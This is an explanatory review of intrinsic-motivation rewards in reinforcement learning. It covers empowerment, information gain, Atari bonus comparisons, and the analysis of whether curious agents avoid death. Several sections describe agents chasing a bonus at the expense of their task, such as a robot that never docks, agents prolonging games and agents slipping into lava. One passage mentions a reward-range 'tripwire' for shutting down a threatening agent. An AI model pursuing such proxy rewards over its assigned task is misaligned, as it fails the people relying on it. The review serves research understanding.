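**Empowerment** is also higher in play mode, where the agent can choose between two digits and so has one bit of control at every display step. It controls nothing when the display is off, and it cannot influence the alarm in either mode. A policy that inspects with probability s earns an average of (1 − s)/2 bits per step, so the policy that maximizes empowerment never inspects.

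Rewarding an agent for visiting states evenly can also go wrong. In a separate example with three states, one action reveals an unknown fact and another leads to a random state. An agent that maximises the entropy of its state visits, the objective Hazan and colleagues studied, always chooses the action that leads to a random state.

Schmidhuber's later form of learning progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its past observations, can fail in a machine with two buttons. One button reveals a fixed unknown bit, and the other produces a random bit, which the machine repeats for ever. If the program that measures description length contains no information about which button reveals the fixed bit, both buttons can earn the same reward. Viteri and colleagues prove that in at least one of the two possible wirings, some optimal policy presses the uninformative button.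 This result is weaker than theirs for the alarm, because other optimal policies may press the informative one.

### When information gain is enough

An agent that maximises information gain inspects the alarm at every fixed horizon and for every discount factor below 1, because inspection gives it one bit immediately and the random label in play mode gives it nothing. But over unlimited time every policy gains exactly two bits, because an agent that plays slowly learns the same amount by listening. After ten silent alarm steps, it assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to the alarm ever ringing. Its average uncertainty goes to zero, so the undiscounted total gives it no reason to inspect.

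A playing agent will eventually be right almost every time if its initial probabilities are correct. But the worst-case error of one half matters when the agent needs a reliable answer for every possible delay, including very long ones to which it gave almost no probability.

The problem disappears if the number of possible worlds is finite. Viteri and colleagues prove that every strict improvement in exploration then increases total undiscounted information gain, provided that the agent has finitely many actions and observations and initially gives each world a nonzero probability. If some policy can reproduce the evidence from every other policy, the policies that maximise total information gain are exactly the ones that can do this. These results hold even if no policy can identify the true world with certainty.

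Suppose the alarm must ring within 100 alarm steps or not at all. After those steps, a playing agent will know whether the alarm rings, so skipping the inspection loses no evidence. The criterion allows unlimited time for collecting evidence, so it doesn't count the delay as a loss. In practice the delay could matter a great deal, because a playing agent learns that the alarm will ring only when it rings.

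The guarantee also extends to some infinite sets of worlds if the initial uncertainty is finite and the set is compact, which roughly means that it contains the limits of its own sequences. The set of worlds in the original alarm environment isn't compact. As the delay grows, the worlds approach one in which the inspection indicates that an alarm will sound but it never does, and the set doesn't include that world.

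Discounting can undo the guarantee. An agent might face a permanent choice between learning one bit now and learning four bits, including that one, in 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the four bits are worth only 0.49 now, so the agent takes the single bit.

How the agent measures a change in belief also matters. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while a second reveals only three of them, one at a time. The information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because several small changes add up to more than one large change. An agent with this reward would have inspected the alarm, but here it chooses the action that reveals less.

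Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds. It adds up a policy's errors in reproducing the evidence from a list of other possible experiments. No algorithm can compute this score in general. They tested simplified versions on 22 small sets of worlds. One version led to lower errors than a measure closely related to information gain in 18 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. Their approach had no wins in an earlier benchmark, and they don't claim that it is better in general.

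The results for the alarm are proofs about optimal policies, and no agent was trained. A learning agent might inspect by chance in some early episodes, so its training data could contain evidence it would never collect under its final policy. It might also fail to find the optimal policy. But the proofs rule out poor learning algorithms or too little training as the explanation for the failures, because under the stated conditions even an agent that learns perfectly with a count bonus, a prediction-error reward or empowerment skips the inspection.

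## Many tasks compared: where intrinsic rewards help and where they distract

Researchers chose Montezuma's Revenge and built the television maze because each poses a special difficulty, so neither shows what an intrinsic reward does in an ordinary task. In larger comparisons, which run the same agents on dozens of tasks, intrinsic rewards greatly improve performance on a few tasks and hurt about as often as they help on the rest.

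### Four bonuses in sixty Atari games

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) combined the Rainbow learning algorithm with each of four bonuses: RND, the ICM curiosity reward, and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. They also ran Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration alone, and with NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus. Every agent had the same learning settings and trained for 200 million frames. As was usual at the time, they chose the weight of each bonus by the final score in Montezuma's Revenge and used it for all 60 games.

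The table gives average scores for the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues classified in 2016 as hard to explore, with sparse rewards. It leaves out PixelCNN, which did about as well as CTS in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Game | ε-greedy alone | RND | CTS pseudo-counts | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
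| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −15.7 |

The bonuses clearly help in Montezuma's Revenge, but in the other six games none beats ε-greedy by a meaningful margin, and in Gravitar they all do worse. Each average comes from only five runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance, especially in Private Eye, where scores fluctuated during training. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts in Montezuma's Revenge, so its much higher published score is probably due in good part to the learning algorithm and the amount of training.

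Across all 60 games, RND's final score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25, lower in 34 and equal in one. CTS pseudo-counts scored higher than ε-greedy in 18 games and lower in 41, while NoisyNets scored higher in 44. Many of these differences are tiny, but some are large. RND scored 2,675 in Chopper Command, against 12,578 for ε-greedy, and CTS scored zero in Elevator Action, against 75,946. But in Seaquest, CTS scored 27,028, against 16,045 for ε-greedy.

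Tuning on a single game could have caused the poor results elsewhere, so Taïga and colleagues retuned the weights for CTS and RND on five other games. The best weight for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while RND's stayed at 0.00005. Scores rose in the games used for tuning, but neither bonus did better in other games where exploration is easy. Training for a billion frames didn't help much either. In the hard games, it improved only RND's results in Montezuma's Revenge, although the researchers concede that tuning the weights for the longer run would probably have improved the results.

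They suspect that Rainbow already provides some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and replays the most informative moments more often, so it can learn from a reward it has received only a few times. Bellemare and colleagues had called the seven games hard because DQN with ε-greedy exploration scored poorly in them. With a stronger learner, scores were no longer poor in most of these games.

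### When a stream of bonuses outweighs the task

A better learning algorithm can explain why adding an intrinsic reward doesn't raise the score, but not why it lowers it. One likely cause of the drop is that maximizing the sum of the two rewards can require different behavior from maximizing the task reward alone.

Suppose the cleaning robot is standing in the playroom, where children keep moving the toys, and earns an intrinsic reward of 1 at every step for as long as it stays. The charger is ten steps away. Docking pays a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring any bonuses on the way, the two choices are worth

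docking: 0.99⁹ × 1 ≈ 0.91

staying: β × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100β

Staying is worth 0.5 when β = 0.005, so the robot docks, but when β = 0.02 staying is worth 2 and the robot never leaves. It gains nothing by playing for a while and docking later, because the value of that plan always lies between the values of docking immediately and staying forever.

| Steps to the charger | Value of docking | Robot stays if β is above |
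|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The further away the task reward is, the smaller the bonus needed to outweigh it. This is a problem because agents most need help with exploration when the reward is distant.

A fading bonus only delays the robot. If the Nth step in the playroom earns β/√N, the robot leaves once the next bonus is smaller than what it loses by docking one step later, which is 0.0091 (1% of 0.91). It leaves after four steps if β = 0.02 and after about 12,000 if β = 1.

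*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in a small grid. The agent earned a task reward of 1 for every step it spent in one spot at the top. Red dots lay along a corridor at the bottom and changed position every episode, so they never became familiar. Over five runs, agents with the RND bonus earned less task reward on average than agents without it, because they were drawn to the dots.

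### Turning the bonus down, or taking it back

The simplest remedy is to lower β during training, so that the agent explores early and concentrates on the task later. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) found in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* that intrinsic rewards disrupted learning if they faded slowly and did too little for exploration if they faded quickly. The right speed depends on when the agent will first find the task reward, which the designer usually doesn't know.

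Chen and colleagues found that steadily decreasing the weight on intrinsic rewards worked better in Atari games than keeping it constant, but no single schedule suited every game. Their own method adjusts the weight automatically. In Carnival, it increased the weight towards the end of training, and the score jumped at the same time.

A designer can also keep the bonus at full strength and take it back when the episode ends. If b_t is the bonus at step t and the last step is T, the final deduction is

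Σ b_t / γ^(T−t)

Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 0.1 on the first of 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, the designer deducts 0.164 on the last step, which equals 0.1 when discounted back to the first step. Every policy's bonuses and deductions then cancel out, so staying in the playroom earns nothing overall, and the best policy for the combined reward is also the best policy for the task, as with potential-based shaping.

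This only works if every episode ends, so the designer has to set a time limit in case the robot never docks. The final deduction also depends on everything the agent did during the episode, so it's hard to predict from the last state alone. The bonus can encourage exploration only until the agent learns to expect the deduction.

### One policy for exploring and another for acting

Schäfer and colleagues trained two policies at once. The first collects all the experience and learns from a weighted sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. The second learns from the same experience but receives only the task reward, and is the one finally used to do the task. In the flat, the first policy could spend most of its time with the toys, and the second could still learn to dock from the few times the first reached the charger.

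The acting policy has to learn from choices it might not have made itself. For algorithms that normally learn only from their own behaviour, the method corrects for this by weighting each observed action by

ρ = π_act(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the policies give to action a in state s. If the acting policy would take an action 90% of the time and the exploring policy 10% of the time, each example counts nine times. If the exploring policy takes it only once in a thousand steps, each example counts 900 times, and a single lucky or unlucky outcome can dominate an update.

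The tests used a hallway and a grid version of the chain of states, with a small penalty for each move towards the goal. In several of these tasks, the acting policy reached the highest returns with less experience than ordinary agents with intrinsic rewards. The second aim was to make the choice of β less critical, but Schäfer and colleagues call their method only marginally more robust. They also saw serious instability in several tasks, which they attribute to growing differences between the two policies.

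Chen and colleagues tested an adapted version of the method that keeps the two policies similar. It averaged zero points in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained on the ordinary sum of the task reward and the RND bonus averaged 2,280. Because they tested an adaptation, the result is weak evidence against the original method, but it suggests that separating the policies is not enough on its own.

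### Letting the task score set the weight

The weight can also respond to the agent's results. Agent57 does this by choosing among policies with different fixed weights. The method of Chen and colleagues, called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight continuously. It starts from a constraint:

maximise J_mixed(π) subject to J_task(π) = max J_task

J_task is the expected return from the task reward, and J_mixed is the expected return from the sum of the task and intrinsic rewards. If an agent could meet this constraint exactly, it would use intrinsic rewards only to choose between policies that were equally good at the task. But nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy for the task reward and uses its return as an estimate.

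A number α, which is never negative, turns the constraint into a weight. The mixed policy learns from

(1 + α) r_task + r_intrinsic

This ranks policies in the same way as r_task + β r_intrinsic with β = 1/(1 + α). At the starting value of α = 0.5, β is 0.67, and if α rose to 4, β would fall to 0.2. Training repeats four steps:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task policy learns from its experience how to earn more task reward.
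2. When the task policy stops improving on the mixed one, they swap roles. The task policy now plays and the mixed policy learns.
3. When this also stops bringing improvement, the algorithm estimates the difference between their task returns. If the mixed policy earns less than the task policy, α rises and the intrinsic reward counts for less. If it earns more, α falls.
4. The mixed policy plays again.

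The update in the third step is

α ← α − c [J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task policy)]

where c is a small step size. The method limits how far the two policies can differ, because each has to learn from the other's experience.

In the grid with the red dots, α fell during roughly the first half million steps, which gave exploration more weight. α levelled off when the agent found the task reward and rose after about a million steps. EIPO agents earned more task reward than agents with RND and slightly more than agents without a bonus, some of which may never have found the goal.

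Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with PPO as the learning algorithm. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method scores higher than a run of another in the same game, averaged over the games. For RND against PPO without a bonus, this probability was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it, much as with Rainbow. For EIPO, it was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67) against PPO without a bonus and 0.59 against a steadily decreasing bonus weight.

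These figures are good evidence that EIPO is the safer choice for a new game, but they don't measure the size of the gain. In the 30 games where RND had helped, EIPO averaged 436 and RND 385, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is PPO without a bonus. Nearly all of both averages comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO scored only 0.2 points, so any success there becomes a very large number on this scale. The medians are 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND, so in a typical game of this group EIPO seems to have lost part of the bonus's benefit.

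EIPO's gains also depended on the intrinsic reward, and were less consistent with ICM than with RND. In Kaboom!, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, which gives a curious agent a large reward. EIPO reduced the damage in such games but could not switch the bonus off completely, since 1/(1 + α) never reaches zero, and it did badly in the driving game Enduro for this reason. Rainbow with ICM had also failed in Enduro, scoring 32 points against 2,153 with ε-greedy.

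### Same rooms, different observations

All these Atari agents learned from screen images, so the comparisons can't separate the value of an intrinsic reward from the agent's ability to recognise what it has already seen. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the observations while keeping the tasks the same. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with sparse rewards in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one version the agent receives a short code for the contents of each cell it sees, and in the other it receives a colour image.

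They tested four intrinsic rewards, each of which encourages a different kind of variety:

- **States:** a count bonus of 1/√N.
- **States and their dynamics:** ICM.
- **Actions:** a reward for the randomness of the agent's own choices. This differs from the entropy objective of Hazan and colleagues, which measures how evenly the agent visits states.
- **Skills:** DIAYN, which trains a set of behaviours and rewards the agent when a classifier can tell from the state which one it is using.

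With cell codes, agents using the count bonus learned fastest in every environment. Agents using the count bonus or ICM also succeeded at the largest key-and-door task, where PPO and the other two rewards failed. With images, the count bonus relied on a hash, a short code computed from the image, to group similar views, and it did poorly in most environments. ICM also did poorly. The reward for random choices did slightly better than the others in two environments, probably because it doesn't need to recognise states.

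With cell codes, DIAYN covered more positions and observations than any other method in most of the environments, yet it had the lowest average return of the four and did worse than PPO alone. The set-up may partly explain the low return, because DIAYN spent 25 of its 40 million frames learning skills without task reward. Even so, an agent can evidently cover much of its environment without learning to do anything useful there.

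### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards in one agent

Intrinsic rewards can also prepare an agent before it has a task. They are then not added to a task reward, so the sum cannot bias the agent's policy. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards for this purpose in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. Their agents, based on DreamerV3, explored without task reward and built a world model, which predicts the results of actions. The researchers then used that model to help train new policies for specific tasks.

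The rewards fall into three families: curiosity (including prediction error, ensemble disagreement and RND), entropy (seeking out rarely visited states) and competency (including empowerment and skill learning). Curiosity did best overall. On 25 simulated control tasks with direct measurements of the body, even before any practice directed at the task, many of the agents matched one trained on the task reward. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the best agent reached only 51% of the level of one trained on the task reward, and many entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration.

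An agent trained with Never Give Up explored Craftax for 5 million steps, then practised the task for 500,000 steps and scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. Exploring first cut the practice with task reward about sixfold, but the first agent used more steps in total, 5.5 million compared with about 3.1 million. The method is therefore worthwhile only when experience without task reward is easy to collect or when several tasks can share the model.

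More complicated rewards often brought no advantage. The table shows the average gains over nine experimental settings.

| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate relative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% | ICM, with separately learned features | 12.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% | CIG, a more complex estimate of information gain | 10.7% |
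| RND | 20.1% | Never Give Up, which adds novelty within the episode | 23.8% |
| Distance to the nearest past states | −1.7% | Proto-RL, with a different learned representation | 25.8% |

The best reward also changed with the environment, the type of observation and how the world model learned its features, so the averages are a poor guide for choosing a reward for a particular task.

### Which tasks benefit, and with which learner

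The Atari studies overlap enough to compare the effect of the same bonus on two different learning algorithms. Each pair of numbers gives the average score without a bonus, then with RND.

| Game | Rainbow | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 → 5,199 | 0.2 → 2,280 |
| Venture | 1,592 → 1,555 | 102 → 1,150 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 → 1,246 | 1,682 → 1,090 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 → 2,675 | 8,225 → 9,466 |
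| James Bond | 722 → 840 | 13,416 → 3,972 |

In Venture, the bonus greatly helps PPO, which otherwise scores very little, but doesn't help Rainbow, which learns the game anyway. Whether a learner already gets a useful amount of task reward without the bonus therefore seems to predict the benefit better than the label "hard to explore" does. This also fits the results on simulated robots with dense task rewards, where Chen and colleagues saw no visible difference between PPO with and without RND. But it doesn't fully explain the results in Gravitar, where both learners do moderately well without the bonus and lose about a third of their score with it.

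It also matters whether new things tend to lie on the way to the task reward. They do in Montezuma's Revenge, where the keys that earn points also lead to new rooms. The red dots and the flashing screen in Kaboom! lead away from the task. The MiniGrid results also show that the agent must be able to tell new states from old ones. Kayal and colleagues cite work in which bonuses that restart in each episode did better when levels had little in common, while bonuses that last for all of training did better when levels shared more structure.

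Implementation details can matter as much as any of these features. In James Bond, RND cut PPO's score by 70%, but when Chen and colleagues rescaled the task reward to keep its size comparable over time, the agent with the same bonus scored 13,474, slightly more than PPO without it. PPO's score without a bonus also varies between experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was 0.2 here and 2,497 in the experiments of Burda and colleagues, who trained for about 20 times as long and gave later task rewards more weight. Depending on the baseline, the same bonus can therefore appear to multiply the score by three or by more than ten thousand.

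Such details probably account for much of the apparent progress from one bonus to the next, since RND and the older pseudo-counts performed almost equally well when everything else was the same. But they don't explain the benefit of bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, which appeared with both learners and in all of these studies that included the game.

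## Video games and a lava grid: whether curious agents avoid dying

An agent can score highly in a video game and still die often, because the game restarts after each death. Burda and colleagues found that agents trained on curiosity alone tended to stay alive, although nothing rewarded them for surviving. In a small grid with lava, agents trained on information gain explored thoroughly but often died. Much of the difference probably comes from how much an agent loses by dying, which we can work out with a short calculation.

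### Games without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and the maze with the television. Each agent's only reward was its error in predicting features of the next image. The researchers recorded the game score but did not use it in training.

They also removed the signal that an episode has ended. A learning algorithm normally receives this signal and counts all later rewards as zero. If the rewards before that point are positive, the signal alone teaches the agent to survive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score. A curious agent that received the signal might therefore play well for reasons unrelated to curiosity.

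The algorithm in this study ignored the end of the game. When the agent died, it next saw the opening of a new game, and its return included any curiosity reward it earned there. Death was therefore "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

Dying usually returned the agent to the start of the game, where it earned almost no curiosity reward because it had seen that part many times and could predict it well. In Breakout, a new game also restores the full, regular wall of bricks. As long as the ball stays in play, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict. The agent therefore earned more curiosity reward by keeping the ball in play, and scored points as a by-product.

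Agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when they used features from a random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Advancing through the game also meant finding unpredictable images, because nobody can predict the details of a new area.

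In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a curious agent playing Pong against the computer tried to prolong the game rather than win it. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game program broke down and changed its background colours at random. In Bowling, the curious agent did better than agents trained on a capped version of the score, and OpenAI thinks this is because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike.

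In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues explain that this happens when the score has little to do with exploration or when the agent explores inefficiently.

The evidence that these agents avoided death is indirect. Burda and colleagues measured scores and episode lengths, mostly over three runs per game, and they suggest that the agents avoided dying because it returned them to the dull opening. They did not test this explanation by changing where a new game starts. If each death led to a newly generated level, the same agents might have been rewarded for dying.

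### Playing with dangerous objects

The agents trained with random network distillation (RND) in Montezuma's Revenge behaved less cautiously. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the jungle game Pitfall!.

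They suggest that dangerous situations remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An agent can stand in a safe corner for thousands of steps, but it can be above a skull only briefly, during a well-timed jump. The RND predictor gets few examples of such moments, so its error stays larger for them.

The rewards in one recorded episode fit this explanation. Burda and colleagues matched many of the peaks in the RND bonus to events in the game. Eight peaks coincided with a narrow escape from an enemy and four with the loss of a life. Losing a life does not end the game, so the agent could earn this bonus without giving up much.

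Even a game over set the agent back only by the time it needed to get to the same point again, because the novelty return continued into the next game. Burda and colleagues found that agents trained on novelty alone discovered more rooms when this return continued than when it stopped at game over. The difference was smaller when the task reward was included.

These observations do not show that RND increased deaths. An agent that can repeatedly jump over a skull has learned to survive close to it, and the researchers did not count deaths with and without the bonus. But the same behavior would be alarming in a physical robot, because one mistimed jump could destroy it.

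### Lava, ice and two kinds of motivation

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, counted agent deaths in a grid of ordinary floor, walls, slippery ice and lava, which ends the episode. The agent starts in the upper right corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to get out. It can reach a larger area at the bottom right by a short route across the ice, where its movements are partly random, or by a longer route on firm floor.

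The first agent uses a table of states, each with a position and a direction. At each step it can move forward, turn left or turn right. It counts the results of its actions, builds a model from the counts, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. It receives no task reward, only one of several intrinsic rewards: novelty, information gain, empowerment, or the sum or product of the last two. The researchers ran it for five rounds of 10,000 steps with each reward.

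Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's action and the next state:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

I(S′; A | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions in state s. The first entropy, H(S′ | s), measures an observer's uncertainty about the next state before learning the action, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is the agent's control over the next state, in bits.

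On open floor, the three actions lead to three different states. If the agent chooses them equally often, the entropy of the next state is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and the entropy once the action is known is zero, so empowerment is 1.585 bits. Suppose that on ice each action has its intended result half the time and the result of each of the other two actions a quarter of the time. The three next states are still equally likely, but knowing the action leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment falls to 0.085 bits. In lava it is zero, because the agent can no longer act.

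The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slipped into the lava. Information gain should in theory fade once the agent knows how random the ice is, but it probably faded too slowly. One visit to a floor cell teaches this agent almost everything about the result of an action there, while each new slip on the ice still changes its estimated probabilities a little.

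The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, but it also never left its starting state. One reason is that empowerment does not shrink with repeated visits, so the agent could keep earning the full reward by turning on the spot. Another is that the model gives every possible next state the same probability for an action the agent has not tried. All untried actions then seem to have the same result, so an unexplored cell appears to offer no control.

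The agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and moved away from uncontrollable places as soon as it had recognised them. It made more discoveries per death than the agent rewarded for information gain alone. The two rewards complement each other here because information gain draws the agent into unexplored cells, and empowerment then rewards it more for being on the floor than on the ice.

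The ratio of discoveries to deaths is only a rough measure of safety. One death in ten discoveries and ten deaths in a hundred give the same ratio, but treating them as equal makes sense only if the agent can start again after dying. The result also comes from a single layout, in which the dangerous places happened to be the ones where the agent lacked control. If the agent could walk into lava from firm floor, it would keep control until the last step.

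### A learned model weakens the effect

The second agent, based on DreamerV3, learned its states from images and explored for a million steps. Its results were similar, but combining the two rewards helped less. With empowerment alone, it explored the whole starting room but still did not get through the gap.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained this agent in four simpler kinds of grid, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or partly random. Afterwards they tested it in new layouts with only a task reward. Novelty and information gain prepared the agent best for predictable grids, and empowerment for partly random ones. The combined rewards usually worked at least as well as either reward alone.

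The agent's behaviour during training suggests why. When rewarded for information gain, it fixated on walls that moved at random, much as curious agents did on the noisy television. With novelty as the reward, it stayed in a small area, because the learned model represented familiar places slightly differently each time, so they kept counting as new. With empowerment, it settled far from walls and lava when the grid was predictable, but kept moving to preserve its influence when the grid was random.

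Both rewards now depended on what the agent had learned to represent. Empowerment can keep an agent away from lava only after the agent's model has learned that lava removes its choices. The agent also calculated empowerment for random actions instead of searching for the maximum, because the exact calculation required too much computation. The experiment did not test these two differences from the tabular version separately, so the cause of the weaker effect is uncertain.

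### What an agent loses by dying

Whether a curious agent avoids death depends on three amounts: the reward it would earn by staying alive, the reward for the death itself, and the reward that follows. Suppose an agent earns an intrinsic reward of 0.1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying alive forever is worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

If death ends all rewards, dying is the better choice when it brings a single surprise worth 12, but not when the surprise is worth 8. In the first case, the agent can choose death without any preference for danger, because dying earns it more reward.

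The calculation changes if a new game follows and the agent's return continues across games. Suppose the start is so familiar that the agent receives only 0.02 per step there, and after 100 steps it is back in a place where it receives 0.1 per step. Its return from the start is then about 4.9, compared with 10 if it had stayed alive. Dying reduces its return by only about 5.1, so a surprise worth 8 is now enough to make death attractive.

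| What follows death | Value of what follows | Death pays if its surprise is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| A familiar start, 100 dull steps | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| A familiar start, 10 dull steps | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| A new place that pays 0.1 at once | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Burda and colleagues continued the return after game over, which removed much of the usual penalty for dying. Their agents could still avoid death because an ordinary death soon becomes predictable. As its surprise approaches zero, even a small loss is enough to deter the agent. If each death set off an unpredictable display, dying would stay surprising, and the same loss might not deter the agent.

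The effect of dying also depends on how far the agent is from the start. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that dies late in the game has to replay a long stretch it knows well. In a small grid, everything is close to the start, so dying lowers the agent's return only slightly if that return includes rewards earned after a restart.

The deaths in the lava grid were mostly side effects of exploring the ice. Suppose the ice pays 0.2 a step and safe floor pays 0.1, but on ice the agent has a probability p of slipping into lava at each step. If death ends all rewards, staying on the ice is worth

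0.2 / [1 − 0.99(1 − p)]

With p = 2%, this is 6.7, so the agent prefers the floor. With p = 1%, it is just over 10, so the agent prefers the ice even though it survives only about 100 steps there on average. Doubling the reward makes up for the shorter survival because, with a discount factor of 0.99, most of the value of a long life comes from its first few hundred steps.

This explanation makes the two results compatible, but it does not prove that they differed because of what the agents lost by dying. The game agents were rewarded for prediction error and the grid agent for information gain, and they also used different learning algorithms.

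### Why negative rewards favour an early death

The reward after death is always zero, so dying loses future reward if every other reward is positive and avoids further losses if every other reward is negative. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each step in the example changes it from 0.1 to −0.1, so staying alive forever is worth −10 instead of 10. The agent then does best to die as soon as it can, although the ranking of its rewards for individual steps has not changed.

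More generally, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return by

c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

where T is the number of steps before the episode ends. If T is the same for every policy, the constant makes no difference to which policy is best. If the agent can influence T by dying, a positive c rewards a long life and a negative c rewards a short one.

Designers can create this problem by accident. Suppose the cleaning robot's charger is 20 steps away, and the robot loses 0.1 for each step before it docks, to make it hurry. Nineteen of these losses followed by a reward of 1 for docking are worth about −0.9. Falling down the stairs straight away is worth 0 unless the designer penalizes it separately.

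*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar point for an idealised agent that knows its environment. Death is the worst possible outcome for the agent if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. In the second case, the agent will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. The paper suggests that designers might use the reward range as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down if it became intelligent enough to threaten people.

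Count bonuses, squared prediction errors, information gain and empowerment are never negative, so if the return stops at death, each of them also gives the agent a small reward for staying alive. Burda and colleagues removed this effect from their curiosity experiments.

### Agents that must try everything

In the examples so far, an agent could learn from one death how to avoid the next. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered an agent that has only one life and must learn its environment from scratch. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

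The theorem covers agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate), the return such an agent gets from its current position onward approaches the best possible from there, with probability 1. The environment may have infinitely many states and may never return to an earlier one. Like Strehl and Littman's criterion, this standard ignores past mistakes, so an agent trapped in a pit still counts as optimal.

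The second condition is the No Heaven Assumption. Cohen and colleagues scale rewards and returns to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can never expect nearly maximal rewards forever.

Under these conditions, any event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some minimum probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops having such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer do anything to destroy itself would have lost much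 of its ability.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every such plan infinitely often:

1. Suppose the agent keeps coming back to a situation but carries out a certain plan there only five times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent completes the plan for the sixth time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never completes the plan a sixth time, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both.
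4. In the second environment, the plan would be worth 1 whenever the agent began the sixth attempt, while the agent's actual value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there.

This contradicts the requirement that it be optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts and any plan a program can describe, including one that destroys the agent.

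The rest of the proof is simple probability. If each attempt has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. As n grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero.

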